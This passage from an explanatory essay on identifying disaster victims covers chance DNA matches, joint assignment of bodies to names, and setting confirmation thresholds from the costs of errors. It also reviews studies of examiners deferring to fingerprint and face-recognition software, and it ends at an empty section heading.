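DNA is far more discriminating, but large operations can still produce chance matches. Brenner and Weir (2003), in *Issues and strategies in the DNA identification of World Trade Center victims*, describe about 15,000 body parts from nearly 3,000 victims. Comparing every part with every victim would take about 45 million comparisons. At most one different-person pair in a million should reach an LR of one million, so the expected number of chance matches at that threshold is up to 45. At an LR of 10 billion, it is below 0.005.

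In 2004, ICMP's database held more than 10,000 DNA profiles from bones and 43,000 from relatives. Its software first looked for pairs that could be parent and child, who share at least one DNA variant at each place tested. Nacic and colleagues report that chance matches were fairly common at this stage, so every tested relative of the missing person also had to fit. INTERPOL's I-Familia, which compares DNA from missing people's relatives and unidentified remains across borders, handles this problem with tables based on the expected number of chance matches. According to Promega's *I-Familia*, the tables help analysts decide whether to review a match, reject it or ask for more DNA.

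A prior of 1/*v* already accounts for the number of names in the search, so analysts should not also reduce the LR for that reason. But they need to account for repeated attempts. Suppose an operator searches with five photographs of a body and reports only the best result. If chance matches occur independently, the false match rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.15%, and the LR of 3,000 falls below 700. An operator who tries several programs, or edits the picture until a name passes the threshold, creates the same problem.

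### One person cannot be two bodies

The 37.5% in the first example is based only on one name having passed. The posterior is higher if the software searched all 5,000 names and no other passed. The name is then wrong only if the right person's score failed, which happens 10% of the time, and a stranger's passed. If chance matches are independent, the posterior is about 86%. If half of the missing people have no usable photograph, it falls to about 52%, because the search cannot rule them out.

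Brenner argues on the DNA-View page that ruling people out helps in any disaster, and that open and closed lists differ only in degree. An LR of 3,000 gives a posterior of 50% against 3,000 other names, but 99% if DNA excludes all but 30 of them. After a Swissair crash, the DNA matches for the last three or four victims could not reach the LR threshold of about one million. Analysts could still name them, because only one combination of the remaining names and bodies fitted the DNA (apart from a pair of identical twins). The World Trade Center laboratory did not use this method, because remains with low LRs usually had poor DNA and someone would have had to check more than a thousand exclusions by hand for each one.

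Analysts can go further and consider all the bodies together. Suppose that bodies A and B are the last two on a closed list, that the unrelated people X and Y are the last two names, and that the comparisons give these LRs:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Body A | 1,000 | 900 |
| Body B | 800 | 1 |

Taken separately, each body fits X best, but only one of them can be X. An analyst who accepts the highest LR first will name A as X, leaving B as Y. But there are only two complete solutions. The LRs for A as X and B as Y multiply to 1,000, whereas those for A as Y and B as X multiply to 720,000. The second solution is 720 times better supported, and with equal priors its probability is about 99.9%.

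*Joint DNA-based disaster victim identification* (Vigeland and Egeland, 2021) presents free software that applies this reasoning. The software first settles the pairs that no other comparison contradicts, then compares every possible solution for the rest. The probability of a pair is the combined weight of the solutions that contain it, divided by the weight of all solutions. Two bodies can't both have a probability above 50% of being the same missing person. The number of solutions grows quickly, and eight bodies and five missing people of the same sex already allow 19,081. In simulations of one family with several missing members, the joint method was right almost every time with five DNA markers, while the best one-at-a-time method needed 20 to do as well.

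Part of the high confidence in Vigeland and Egeland's plane crash example comes from the prior. One body had an LR of 929 for a missing person, below their threshold of 10,000, yet the joint analysis gave the pair a probability of 99.9%. Once the other pairs were settled, only two solutions remained, one with this match and one without, and the calculation gave both the same prior. Equal priors may be reasonable for eight bodies from one aircraft, but they would favour a match far too much for a body found after an earthquake with thousands missing. Vigeland and Egeland include these probabilities for reference and think decision makers should choose the prior.

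Narahara, Tamaki and Yamada (2013), in *Application of permanents of square matrices for DNA identification in multiple-fatality cases*, tested a related method on simulated closed disasters. They concentrated on difficult cases, where the available relatives' DNA could neither confirm nor exclude a match. At a threshold of 99.9%, the joint method identified 18.8% of the true pairs and the usual LR method 5.5%, with no false matches for either. Even with the joint method, more than four-fifths of the true pairs would still have been put on hold. The method also allows for unrecovered bodies and unreported victims by giving them the average DNA profile of the population.

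Joint assignment can also spread a mistake. If a board has wrongly given X's name to one body, the software will exclude X as a candidate for the right body and may match that body to somebody else. Earlier identifications therefore have to stay open to revision. A complete set of names is not by itself evidence that the names are right, as the Yak-42 identifications showed.

### What laboratories got wrong in an exercise

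Even experienced DNA laboratories find these calculations difficult. The Spanish and Portuguese-speaking working group of the International Society for Forensic Genetics (GHEP-ISFG) gave 11 laboratories an exercise based on an invented conflict with 193 missing people. The laboratories received 87 DNA profiles from a mass grave containing the mixed remains of at least 58 people, and 286 profiles from relatives. *GHEP-ISFG collaborative simulated exercise for DVI/MPI* (Vullo, Romero and colleagues, 2016) reports that every laboratory correctly worked out which remains belonged to the same body.

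Matching the remains to families went less well. Some laboratories agreed on the correct results, but others reported LRs that differed by several orders of magnitude. Some had left out part of a family's DNA data, and some had compared the wrong hypotheses. Many had mishandled the prior odds.

With 193 people missing, a wrong prior can change the result a great deal. An LR of 1,000 gives a posterior of 99.9% with the even prior customary in paternity tests, but only 84% with an equal prior of 1 in 193 for each missing person. With equal priors, a match in this exercise needed an LR of about 192,000 to reach 99.9%.

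The group later ran a simulated air crash, described in *Second GHEP-ISFG exercise for DVI* (2021). Laboratories again made mistakes with hypotheses, family data and prior odds. In families with several victims, some laboratories identified one relative first and then unnecessarily used that person's DNA to identify the others. Because of such errors, some laboratories failed to identify victims who could have been identified from the data.

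## Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

To decide which names to confirm, a laboratory needs to know how bad it would be to confirm a wrong name and how bad it would be to withhold a right one, even when it has calculated every posterior probability correctly. Officials who require 99.9% or 99.95% have in effect weighed those harms against each other, even if they never wrote the judgement down, and the weighting can be worked out from the threshold with simple algebra.

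### The rule for confirming or withholding

Suppose an identification board can only confirm a name or withhold it. Let *p* be the probability that the name is right, *F* the cost of a false match and *M* the cost of withholding a true name. Correct decisions cost nothing. Confirming costs *F* if the name is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Withholding costs *M* if the name is right, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Confirming is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to

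*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni (2016), in *The decisionalization of individualization*, derive the same rule for fingerprints in terms of odds, under which an examiner makes an identification when the odds in favour exceed *F*/*M*. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either error. In their example, someone who thinks a false identification is 50 times worse than a missed one needs odds of 50 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

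A threshold of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, so a board that uses it treats a false match as 999 times as bad as withholding a true name. Raising the threshold to 99.95% roughly doubles that ratio, to 1,999. A board that accepted no risk of a false match would need an infinite ratio and could never confirm anyone.

The ratio compares the harm of the two errors in a single case and does not show how often each will happen. For example, if good DNA evidence makes every identification more than 99.9999% probable, a board with a 99.9% threshold withholds no names.

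The same rule determines how strong a board's evidence must be. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) shows that new evidence justifies changing the decision when its likelihood ratio reaches the cost ratio divided by the prior odds. If 5,000 people are missing and each has the same prior probability of being the match, a cost ratio of 50 requires a likelihood ratio of about 250,000, which is a twentieth of what a 99.9% threshold requires.

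### Holding a name for another test

Withholding is final in that calculation, but a real board can put the case on hold and order another test. Let the test cost *c*, including the extra wait, and let *d* be the probability that it exposes a wrong name. Assume that it never rejects a right one. Confirming now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the board tests first, it pays *c*, and a false match survives only when the test misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *F*. Testing first is better than confirming when

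(1 − *p*) × *d* × *F* > *c*

Suppose officials measure every cost in days of one family's waiting. A true name that nobody ever confirms costs 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and a false match costs 1,000 times as much, so the threshold for confirming or withholding is 99.9%. One body has a proposed name with a probability of 99.95%. A dental comparison would take 30 days and cost the equivalent of another 20, and it would expose a wrong name 98% of the time. Its expected benefit is

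0.0005 × 0.98 × 10,000,000 = 4,900 days

The test's expected benefit is almost 100 times its cost of 50 days, even though the name has already passed the threshold. On these figures, the board should skip the test only if the probability is above about 99.9995%. A threshold set without considering a low-cost further test is therefore too low.

Without a further test, a name below 99.9% is withheld, so a test helps only if passing it would lift the name over the threshold. Such a test is worth ordering when *p* × *M* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *F*. This holds for the dental comparison from a probability of about 95.3%, but a DNA comparison with the missing person's own sample can help at much lower probabilities. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* cites European guidelines that put the chance of two full siblings sharing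 a profile at about 1 in 100,000. If a DNA test missed only one wrong name in 100,000 and also took 50 days, it would be worth ordering from a probability of about 1.5%.

Doctors face the same choice between treating a patient, testing further and doing nothing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and acts on the result.

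The value of *d* depends on whether the test provides new information. Running the same face program on the same photograph again will almost never expose an error, so it isn't worth even a day's wait. If a body has no dental records, no fingerprints on file and no known relatives, there may be no useful test to order, and a hold then has the same effect as withholding the name permanently.

In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) defend inconclusive answers against some forensic scientists' criticism that they are unhelpful. They give a correct answer a value of 1 and a wrong one a value of 0. If an identification has probability *p* of being correct, making it is therefore worth *p* on average, and excluding the person is worth 1 − *p*. An inconclusive answer has a fixed value, α. To set α, decision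 makers ask how likely an identification would have to be correct before they would risk making it rather than give an inconclusive answer. Someone who answers 99.9% should identify above 99.9%, exclude below 0.1% and report anything in between as inconclusive. Abolishing the inconclusive answer makes sense only if α is below 0.5, which means being willing to make an identification that is more likely wrong than right rather than leave the question open.

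The fixed value is a simplification. For a body in a mortuary, a hold does more harm if the proposed name is right, because that person's family is waiting for no reason.

### Decisions that cannot be reversed

A board that holds a body today can release it next month, but it can't undo a cremation. Economists call the advantage of waiting in such cases quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The idea dates from 1974 and applies readily to identification.

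Suppose the dental result will arrive in 30 days whatever the board decides, and that discovering a false match after the funeral would do as much harm as *K* days of delay. Waiting avoids this harm, so its expected benefit is (1 − *p*) × *d* × *K* days, which must exceed the 30 days of delay. A cremation can't be corrected, so *K* is the full 10 million days. For a burial in a recorded grave, suppose *K* is a tenth of that. If the name has a probability of 99.999%, the expected benefit of waiting is 98 days for a cremation but only about 10 for a burial. The family can therefore bury the body now, but should not cremate it until the result arrives.

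Humanitarian guidance follows the same logic without assigning numbers. The ICRC's *Guiding Principles for Dignified Management of the Dead in Humanitarian Emergencies* (2021) recommends storing unidentified bodies or burying them temporarily in traceable graves, and avoiding cremation. In *Ensuring dignity of dead bodies and emotional closure for surviving family is essential*, the ICRC, the World Health Organization and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies warn that rushed disposal deprives families of the chance to identify their dead and has no public health benefit. They also oppose cremation before a positive identification.

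Delay harms families whose religion requires prompt cremation, and the guiding principles also call for respecting such customs. A mortuary can reduce this conflict by testing those bodies first and keeping a bone sample from each.

### A different threshold for each action

*F* and *M* depend on what officials will do with a name. The cost ratios in this table are invented, and its last column assumes 5,000 missing people with equal priors.

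| Action | Cost of acting on a wrong name, compared with not acting on a right one | Threshold | LR needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the name for an examiner | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Request DNA or other records | 1 to 19 | 5% | 260 |
| Tell the family of a probable match | 19 to 1 | 95% | 95,000 |
| Release the body for a recorded burial | 999 to 1 | 99.9% | 5 million |
| Allow cremation | 9,999 to 1 | 99.99% | 50 million |

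An examiner who looks at a wrong name loses a few minutes, but leaving out the right name may end the search. A request for DNA takes laboratory time and can frighten a family, who will guess why the police are asking. Cremation has the highest threshold because *F* is larger and *M* is smaller. If the family can already have a death certificate and a burial, refusing cremation harms them much less than refusing to confirm the name would.

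With these ratios, the 37.5% probability from the earlier face example is more than high enough to justify requesting DNA, but far too low to justify telling a family that their relative is probably dead.

A low threshold need not overwhelm the laboratory. The probabilities for one body add up to at most 100%, so no more than 20 names can reach a 5% threshold. A hundred photographs of unidentified people could still generate up to 2,000 requests, so the cost of a request has to include the laboratory capacity it uses.

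Laboratories already grade DNA candidates in a similar way. In *Streamlining the decision-making process for international DNA kinship matching*, Laurent, Fischer and colleagues (2022) set likelihood ratio (LR) cut-offs that sort candidates by the strength of the evidence and the expected share of chance matches, and they provide a decision tree for the next step.

### Argentina's missing grandchildren

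The usual DNA threshold would miss many of the right people in Argentina's search for children abducted during its last dictatorship. The regime murdered their parents, and many of the children may be alive under other names. The country's national genetic data bank, founded in 1987, holds DNA from about 300 families looking for a grandchild and from more than 10,000 people who doubt their origins, with about 100 more joining each month. Most of the families have no parent or sibling of the missing person to test, because the parents' bodies are also missing. The bank therefore has to compare each person with grandparents, uncles, cousins or great-grandparents, who share less of the missing person's DNA.

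Marsico, Vigeland and colleagues (2021), in *Making decisions in missing person identification cases with low statistical power*, studied 274 of these families. For each one, they simulated the DNA of 10,000 possible missing grandchildren, consistent with the relatives' actual profiles, and calculated how often the LR would reach 10,000, a common threshold for a potential match. They also calculated how often the DNA would rule out an unrelated person completely. In more than 70% of the families, both outcomes had a probability of at least 90%.

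For the others, a threshold of 10,000 produced almost no false positives but missed many true grandchildren. Marsico and colleagues therefore calculated a separate "LR decision threshold" for each family. They simulated related and unrelated people, and recorded the false positive and false negative rates at every whole-number threshold from 1 to 10,000. If one rate is plotted against the other, a perfect test sits at the point where both are zero. They chose the threshold closest to that point, after giving false positives ten times the weight of false negatives. These are the results for six difficult families:

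| Family | True grandchildren missed at an LR of 10,000 | LR decision threshold | True grandchildren missed at that threshold | False positives per 10,000 unrelated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 99% | 6 | 53% | 210 |
| F6 | 77% | 8 | 21% | 120 |
| F7 | 46% | 10 | 3% | 20 |
| F8 | 28% | 12 | 2% | 10 |
| F9 | 44% | 7 | 2% | 30 |
| F10 | 100% | 6 | 47% | 240 |

(For F8, the paper also gives a figure that implies 38% missed at 10,000.)

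For families F7, F8 and F9, the lower threshold finds nearly everyone and requires at most a few dozen extra tests. For F5 and F10, it still misses about half, because the available relatives are too distant to provide enough information at any threshold. The alternatives were worse for these two families. Limiting the false negative rate to 3% would have meant retesting the whole database, and a fixed LR of 10 would have missed 61% and 64% of true grandchildren.

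An LR of 6 is far too weak to identify someone. If F5's grandchild is in a database of 10,000 people, only about one in 450 of those who pass will be the right person, and for F7 it is about one in 22. Marsico and colleagues use the threshold only to choose people for further tests, which can compare more DNA markers or types of DNA that pass down one side of a family. In F5, for example, mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, could exclude anyone who doesn't share it with the great-grandmother. A false positive therefore leads to an extra test and perhaps false hope, but a false negative goes unnoticed because nobody looks again at a person whose score fell short.

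The ten-to-one weighting applies to error rates in a whole population, while the 999-to-one ratio behind a 99.9% threshold compares the harm of individual errors, so the two are not directly comparable. If one person in 10,000 is the right one, weighing the harm of each error justifies a cut-off at an LR of 6 when missing the grandchild is about 1,700 times as bad as one unnecessary test. That ratio seems reasonable for a family that has searched for more than forty years.

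Different thresholds for different families are harder to justify. Someone with an LR of 8 would get further tests as a candidate for F5 but not for F8, although the evidence is equally strong and the test costs the same. Under the cost rule, the cut-off should change with the prior and the costs, but not with how informative the family's DNA usually is. Marsico and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian decision theory is an alternative, which would require explicit priors and costs. Their method does not require these, but it leads to this inconsistency.

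More testing also reduces the problem directly. An earlier analysis of the same data bank, described in ISHI News' *Evaluating the Statistical Power of DNA-Based Identification*, found that 58 families, a third of those examined, had less than an 80% chance of reaching an LR of 10,000 when compared with the right person. The bank later increased the number of DNA markers from 15 to 23, which raised the median chance from 81% to 92%. For one family it rose from 37% to 91%, but for F10 it stayed at zero.

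### The case against very high thresholds

When a missing person's death isn't confirmed, the family doesn't know whether to mourn or keep looking, which psychologists call ambiguous loss. *The rights of migrants to the identification of their dead* (Cattaneo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2022) cites research linking ambiguous loss to depression, post-traumatic stress and family conflict. Families can also face legal problems. Orphans can't be adopted or sent to live with relatives unless someone can produce their parents' death certificates, and a widow may be unable to inherit. *Why identification matters* presents six cases from the University of Milan's forensic laboratory in which relatives needed such certificates. The laboratory's staff selected these cases because they raised legal problems, so the cases don't show how common those problems are.

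A uniform threshold also affects groups unequally. A passenger on a European airline probably has dental records and a toothbrush at home that can supply DNA. A migrant who drowns may have neither, and the relatives may live in a country that no investigator has contacted. Mavroudas and colleagues found that Greek forensic services had identified 342 of 592 initially unidentified bodies, only 32 of them migrants. They counted a body as a migrant's only if it had been identified or came from a known shipwreck, so their figures don't give the share of dead migrants who remain unnamed. They also describe the lack of databases and family samples, which keeps *p* low however carefully mortuary staff work.

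Suppose 100 bodies each have a proposed name that is 99.5% likely to be right, and no further test is possible. A board that requires 99.9% leaves 100 families waiting indefinitely to avoid, on average, half a false match. That decision is justified only if one false match is worse than leaving 199 families without their dead. If the board chose 99.9% because it judged a false match 999 times as harmful as withholding a correct name, but it had underestimated the harm of withholding tenfold, the right threshold would be 99.0%, and it should confirm all 100.

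The harms to the two families directly affected are hard to add up to a ratio of 999. If a false match only caused two missed matches, *F* would be 2*M* and the threshold only 67%. The rest of the ratio has to come from the false funeral, the chance that the named person is alive, and the loss of trust among every other family when an error is discovered. Those harms are serious, but nobody has measured them.

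High thresholds also give some protection against miscalculation. If a system overstates its likelihood ratios sixfold, a name that just meets a board's 99% threshold is only about 94% likely to be correct, but a name that just meets a 99.9% threshold is still more than 99% likely to be correct. Lower thresholds are therefore easier to defend for well-tested DNA methods than for face comparison.

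Lower thresholds also make every identification weaker evidence. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models fingerprint examiners, whose identifications have a likelihood ratio of about 500 at their usual threshold. A slight reduction in the threshold lowers this to about 250, and a larger one lowers it to 39. A family told only that a body has been "identified" can't know whether theirs was a clear case or a borderline one.

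Accepting more kinds of evidence is different from lowering the threshold. Cattaneo and colleagues point to growing support for using any trait that can prove identity beyond reasonable doubt, such as a distinctive scar or bone. The extra evidence helps people without dental records by raising *p*, and a board can accept it while still requiring 99.9%.

Officials could also make the identification provisional. They could tell the family which name they propose and how sure they are, bury the body in a recorded grave, keep a DNA sample, and leave both the body and the missing person in the search. This would give the family a grave to visit without closing another family's case. But it would be hard to live with, since a later test might show that the body is someone else's. Some legal systems may also have no category for a provisional identification.

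An orphan who needs a death certificate may only have to prove that the parent died, without identifying the parent's body. Reliable evidence that someone was aboard a boat with no survivors could make the death almost certain even if every proposed match to a body remains doubtful. Separating the two questions would let a court settle the family's legal position without risking the release of a stranger's remains to them.

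When a proposed identification falls below the threshold, the best response is often to pay for the missing test. According to Cattaneo and colleagues, no office in Italy is clearly responsible for funding the identification of a body when there is no crime to investigate. Some proposed identifications therefore stay below the threshold because nobody has collected a relative's DNA. Lowering the threshold in those cases would save the state money, but families would bear the added risk of error. The case for a lower threshold is much stronger when no affordable test would help.

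### Who should set the costs

Forensic scientists disagree about whether they should decide how to weigh the errors. Marsico and colleagues say that the scientist should select the weights, which is sensible when the question is how many extra DNA tests a laboratory can handle. According to the 2019 paper on inconclusive decisions, judging the harm of a false identification is outside a scientist's competence. That is the better rule for releasing a body, because knowing how to calculate *p* does not help anyone judge how bad it is to bury the wrong person. *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications* likewise describes the posterior threshold as a matter of policy.

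Before any disaster, a coroner or public authority could consult families of the missing, then set the ratios and publish them. Setting them in advance makes it harder to lower a threshold to meet a minister's deadline for bringing the coffins home, as happened in effect after the Yak-42 crash. Under the ICRC's principles, authorities should consult families throughout the process, though the principles do not state that families should decide how much risk to take.

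Some relatives would accept more risk than the authority does. A mother who has waited ten years might accept a body that is 95% likely to be her son's. But if the name is wrong, she is burying someone else's child, and that child's family can't agree to the risk because nobody knows who they are. She can waive only her own family's share of *F*. With a 999-to-one ratio, if half of *F* is harm to her family and she waives that half, the threshold falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. Even if her family's share is 90%, it falls only to 99.0%.

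Sometimes everyone at risk can be asked. If two bodies and two names remain at the end of a closed list, the two families could agree to bury both bodies together without needing to know which was which. Families can also decide when to hear about a possible match, since that choice mostly affects them. Some would want to know at 50% confidence, and others only once the board had confirmed the name. An interviewer collecting ante-mortem data could ask them at the start.

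## How examiners defer to the machine's suggestion

Checking a proposed name is useful only if the check has a good chance of exposing a wrong one. An examiner who has already seen the software's suggestion may be less likely to catch the error. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The order of a candidate list can cause it by drawing attention to the top, and a score or verdict on the screen can cause it by giving the examiner an answer to agree with. A large search also makes mistakes more likely, even for an examiner who ignores ranks and scores, because it fills the list with people who look alike.

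### The order of the list

The best evidence on the effect of candidate order comes from working fingerprint examiners who did not know they were being tested. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, added 160 partial fingerprints to the routine casework of 23 examiners. Each partial print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from an automated search. About half the lists contained the right person's print, which the researchers had placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners had to compare every candidate and made 55,200 comparisons.

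Moving the right print within the machine's ranking had little effect on how often the examiners missed it. They missed it in 26% of cases when it came first, 31% when it was near the bottom and 26% when it came last, and chance could explain the differences. But they spent longer on the right print when it came first than anywhere else. In quick comparisons, they were also more likely to miss it when it was lower down, so an examiner in a hurry seems to depend more on the ranking.

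The examiners made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases they marked more than one print on the same list as a match, probably by pressing the wrong button. The other 12, about one for every 300 lists, were also concentrated at the top of the list.

The top candidates were also the ones the software scored as most similar, so resemblance, rather than position, could explain these errors. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some errors occurred on lists where the right print was lower down. That isn't conclusive, since a stranger's print can look more like a smudged mark than the right one does. Their second experiment is more convincing. They shuffled the candidates in some of the lists, and false identifications still clustered at the top, although the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

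Changing the displayed scores had no overall effect on how often examiners missed the right print, though in a third experiment they looked longer at candidates with higher scores. The gallery held the prints of only about 3,000 people, while police databases can hold tens of millions of prints, so close lookalikes were probably rare in the gallery.

### Lookalikes from a large search

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people distinguish a person from lookalikes. They used real Australian passport photographs and software from Cognitec, which also made the algorithm in the Australian mortuary study. For each photograph, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older picture of the right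 person. They then showed participants the faces in random order.

Passport staff who check such lists daily gave the correct answer 48% of the time, and so did untrained people. Because half the lists did not contain the right person, someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69%. They chose a wrong face less often than the other groups but missed the right one just as often. Passport staff with more years in the job were no more accurate than newer colleagues, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

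The task was hard partly because the two photographs of an adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain the many errors on lists that did not contain the right person. The error rate was 30% in an earlier experiment that used ten faces people had selected from a much smaller collection. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds strangers who are more easily mistaken for the right person. Consistent with this, people did slightly better on faces that were not white (52%) than on white faces (48%), perhaps because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white and the software had more white lookalikes to choose from.

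A larger gallery is more likely to contain the right person, but it makes the examiner's task harder. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) points out that a search is useful only if a person then decides whether the right face is on the list it returns.

The best-known error after a large database search involved a fingerprint. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spanish police found a print on a bag that had held detonators. The FBI searched its database, and the print of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, was fourth on the candidate list. An FBI examiner identified the print from the bag as Mayfield's, and three other examiners confirmed it. The FBI arrested him in May, although Spanish police had told it in April that their own comparison was negative. The Spanish police later matched the print to an Algerian man.

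The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and found that an unusual resemblance between the two prints had misled the examiners. After noticing it, they began to find details in the unclear Madrid print that they knew from Mayfield's clear one, and they explained away the differences.

Mayfield was fourth on the list, so the ranking does not explain the mistake. The size of the search explains more of it, because a close coincidental resemblance is more likely in a larger database. Dror and Wertheim note that examiners may need to demand more similarity after such a search than they did when comparing a print with those of a few suspects. The confirmations were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the confirming examiners looked at the same deceptively similar prints and did not start from a neutral position.

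### A verdict on the screen

In Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, 376 volunteers in Maryland compared 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or from another human. The labels contained no information, because half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same" and the other half saw it labelled "different".

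| Label | Said "same" when the faces matched | Said "same" when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers distinguished matching from non-matching pairs about as well with labels as without. The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before someone called them the same person. For borderline pairs, labels shifted answers by about one step on the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

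These figures also show that such a check adds little. An answer of "same" had a likelihood ratio of 3.7 without a label (0.70 / 0.19) and 2.9 with a "same person" label (0.72 / 0.25). In the earlier example with 5,000 missing people, a face match gave a 37.5% probability that the name was right. Agreement from one of these volunteers would raise that to about 69% if they had not seen the machine's verdict and 63% if they had. Both figures are probably too high for a real search, because strangers the machine wrongly matches are harder to reject than average strangers.

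Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used more realistic verdicts. In five online experiments, about 600 members of the public in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces without help. They then judged another 84, either with a machine's verdict or, in a control group, without one. The verdicts came from a real face recognition program, which got every pair right, so the researchers added errors. In the first four experiments, they reversed its verdict on the pairs that were hardest for it.

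In a later study, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people in the United States gave an answer for each pair, saw the verdict and answered again. The table shows the share of correct answers in the main versions of both studies.

| Version | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock: verdict only | 98% | 75% | 83% |
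| Verdict and similarity score | 98% | 76% | 87% |
| Less accurate machine | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Very inaccurate machine | 55% | 74% | 74% |
| Machine wrong on pairs people find easy | 90% | 75% | 83% |
| Machine wrong on pairs people find hard | 90% | 77% | 83% |
| Hua and colleagues: limited viewing time | 92% | 65% | 79% |

With any reasonably accurate machine, people did better than they had alone but worse than the machine. In the first version of the experiment, each person made about 14 errors in 84 pairs with the machine's help, but the machine itself got only two wrong. At least 12 of the 14 errors must therefore have come from rejecting a correct verdict, and at most two from deferring to a wrong one.

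People still followed some of the wrong verdicts. When the machine wrongly called two different people the same, accuracy on those pairs was 15 percentage points lower than without a verdict, though this result comes from only two pairs. This is the more dangerous kind of error when identifying the dead, because it produces false matches. Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy even on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Carragher and Hancock had expected people to catch the machine's errors on these pairs. Adding a similarity score to the verdict made no reliable difference.

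Hua and colleagues showed each pair for two, five or ten seconds. People changed their answer from "same" to "different", or the reverse, in 18% of trials after two seconds and 15% after ten. They followed the machine more often when they were unsure, but their uncertainty did not help them recognise when the machine was wrong. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the machine's answer in 30% of trials where the machine was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been "definitely" sure, they switched in about 7% in both cases.

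Time pressure did not clearly make people accept more of the machine's errors. The study included only two errors for each viewing time, so it could have missed such an effect. A preliminary experiment with easier faces showed the same general pattern, but its results were not statistically significant.

### When people and machines do better together

When a person and a face recognition program work separately, a weighted average of their answers can be more accurate than either answer alone. Carragher and Hancock cite several studies with this result, including one from 2018 with forensic examiners. In these studies, people did not see the machine's answer before giving their own.

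A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a program wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of different people, an examiner working alone wrongly accepts 10%, and an identification requires both to agree. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong name for 0.1% of such pairs. If the examiner sees the program's verdict and simply follows it half the time, the rate rises to 0.55%:

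0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.0055

The file would look the same in both cases, with one match by the program and one by the examiner. (Requiring agreement also costs some right names. If the program and the examiner each accept 90% of correct pairs independently, both accept only 81%.)

Independence also requires the program and the examiner to find different pairs difficult. Carragher and Hancock found that when two photographs showed the same person, pairs that the program scored low were often hard for people too (a correlation of 0.56). For photographs of different people, the correlation between high scores and human difficulty was weaker, at 0.27, so an examiner may be able to catch some of the program's false matches. The improvement from combining their judgements also depends on weighting each by its past accuracy, so an organisation must keep records of how accurate the program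 and the examiner have been.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that software helped people notice mismatches when these were rare, although it could also bias them. With living faces and an accurate program, people who saw the program's verdict still did better than people who worked alone, so banning machine suggestions could make results worse.

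### Face matches in police work

Evidence from real investigations is much less tidy than laboratory evidence, but it is important because laboratory volunteers have nothing at stake. The Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), a joint investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, examined arrests after the riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020. It found at least one case in which police had identified several people by face recognition, with no public witness to confirm that they were at the scene. Some of the images showed only the side or back of a head.

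That case concerned the killing of a police constable and had 29 defendants. The investigating officer said police had identified all of them with face recognition and image enhancement software. A prosecutor told the high court that the enhancement software was enough to identify the right person. Lawyers for two of the men said that police had not held an identification parade for either, and that the men's clothes differed between the videos police had linked. One of the two men spent more than four and a half years in jail without a trial, and the other about two. By the time of the investigation, 27 of the 29 defendants were on bail and a court had discharged one.

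Much of this account comes from defendants and their lawyers, and no trial has tested it. Delhi police say they used face recognition in over 750 of the 758 riot cases. According to media reports that Pulitzer Center cites, more than 80% of the cases heard so far had ended in acquittal or discharge. That does not show how many of the matches were wrong, because cases can fail for many other reasons.

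In the system described, a police officer sets the minimum score and picks the match from the candidate list. An officer who already suspects someone on the list can choose that person, and the match will still be recorded as the software's. Automation bias then adds to the officer's own expectations, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

Delhi police acquired the software under a 2018 court direction on missing children, and later also used it in criminal investigations. Officers who have learned to treat a match as conclusive in one kind of case may well do the same in the other.

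### What changes in a mortuary

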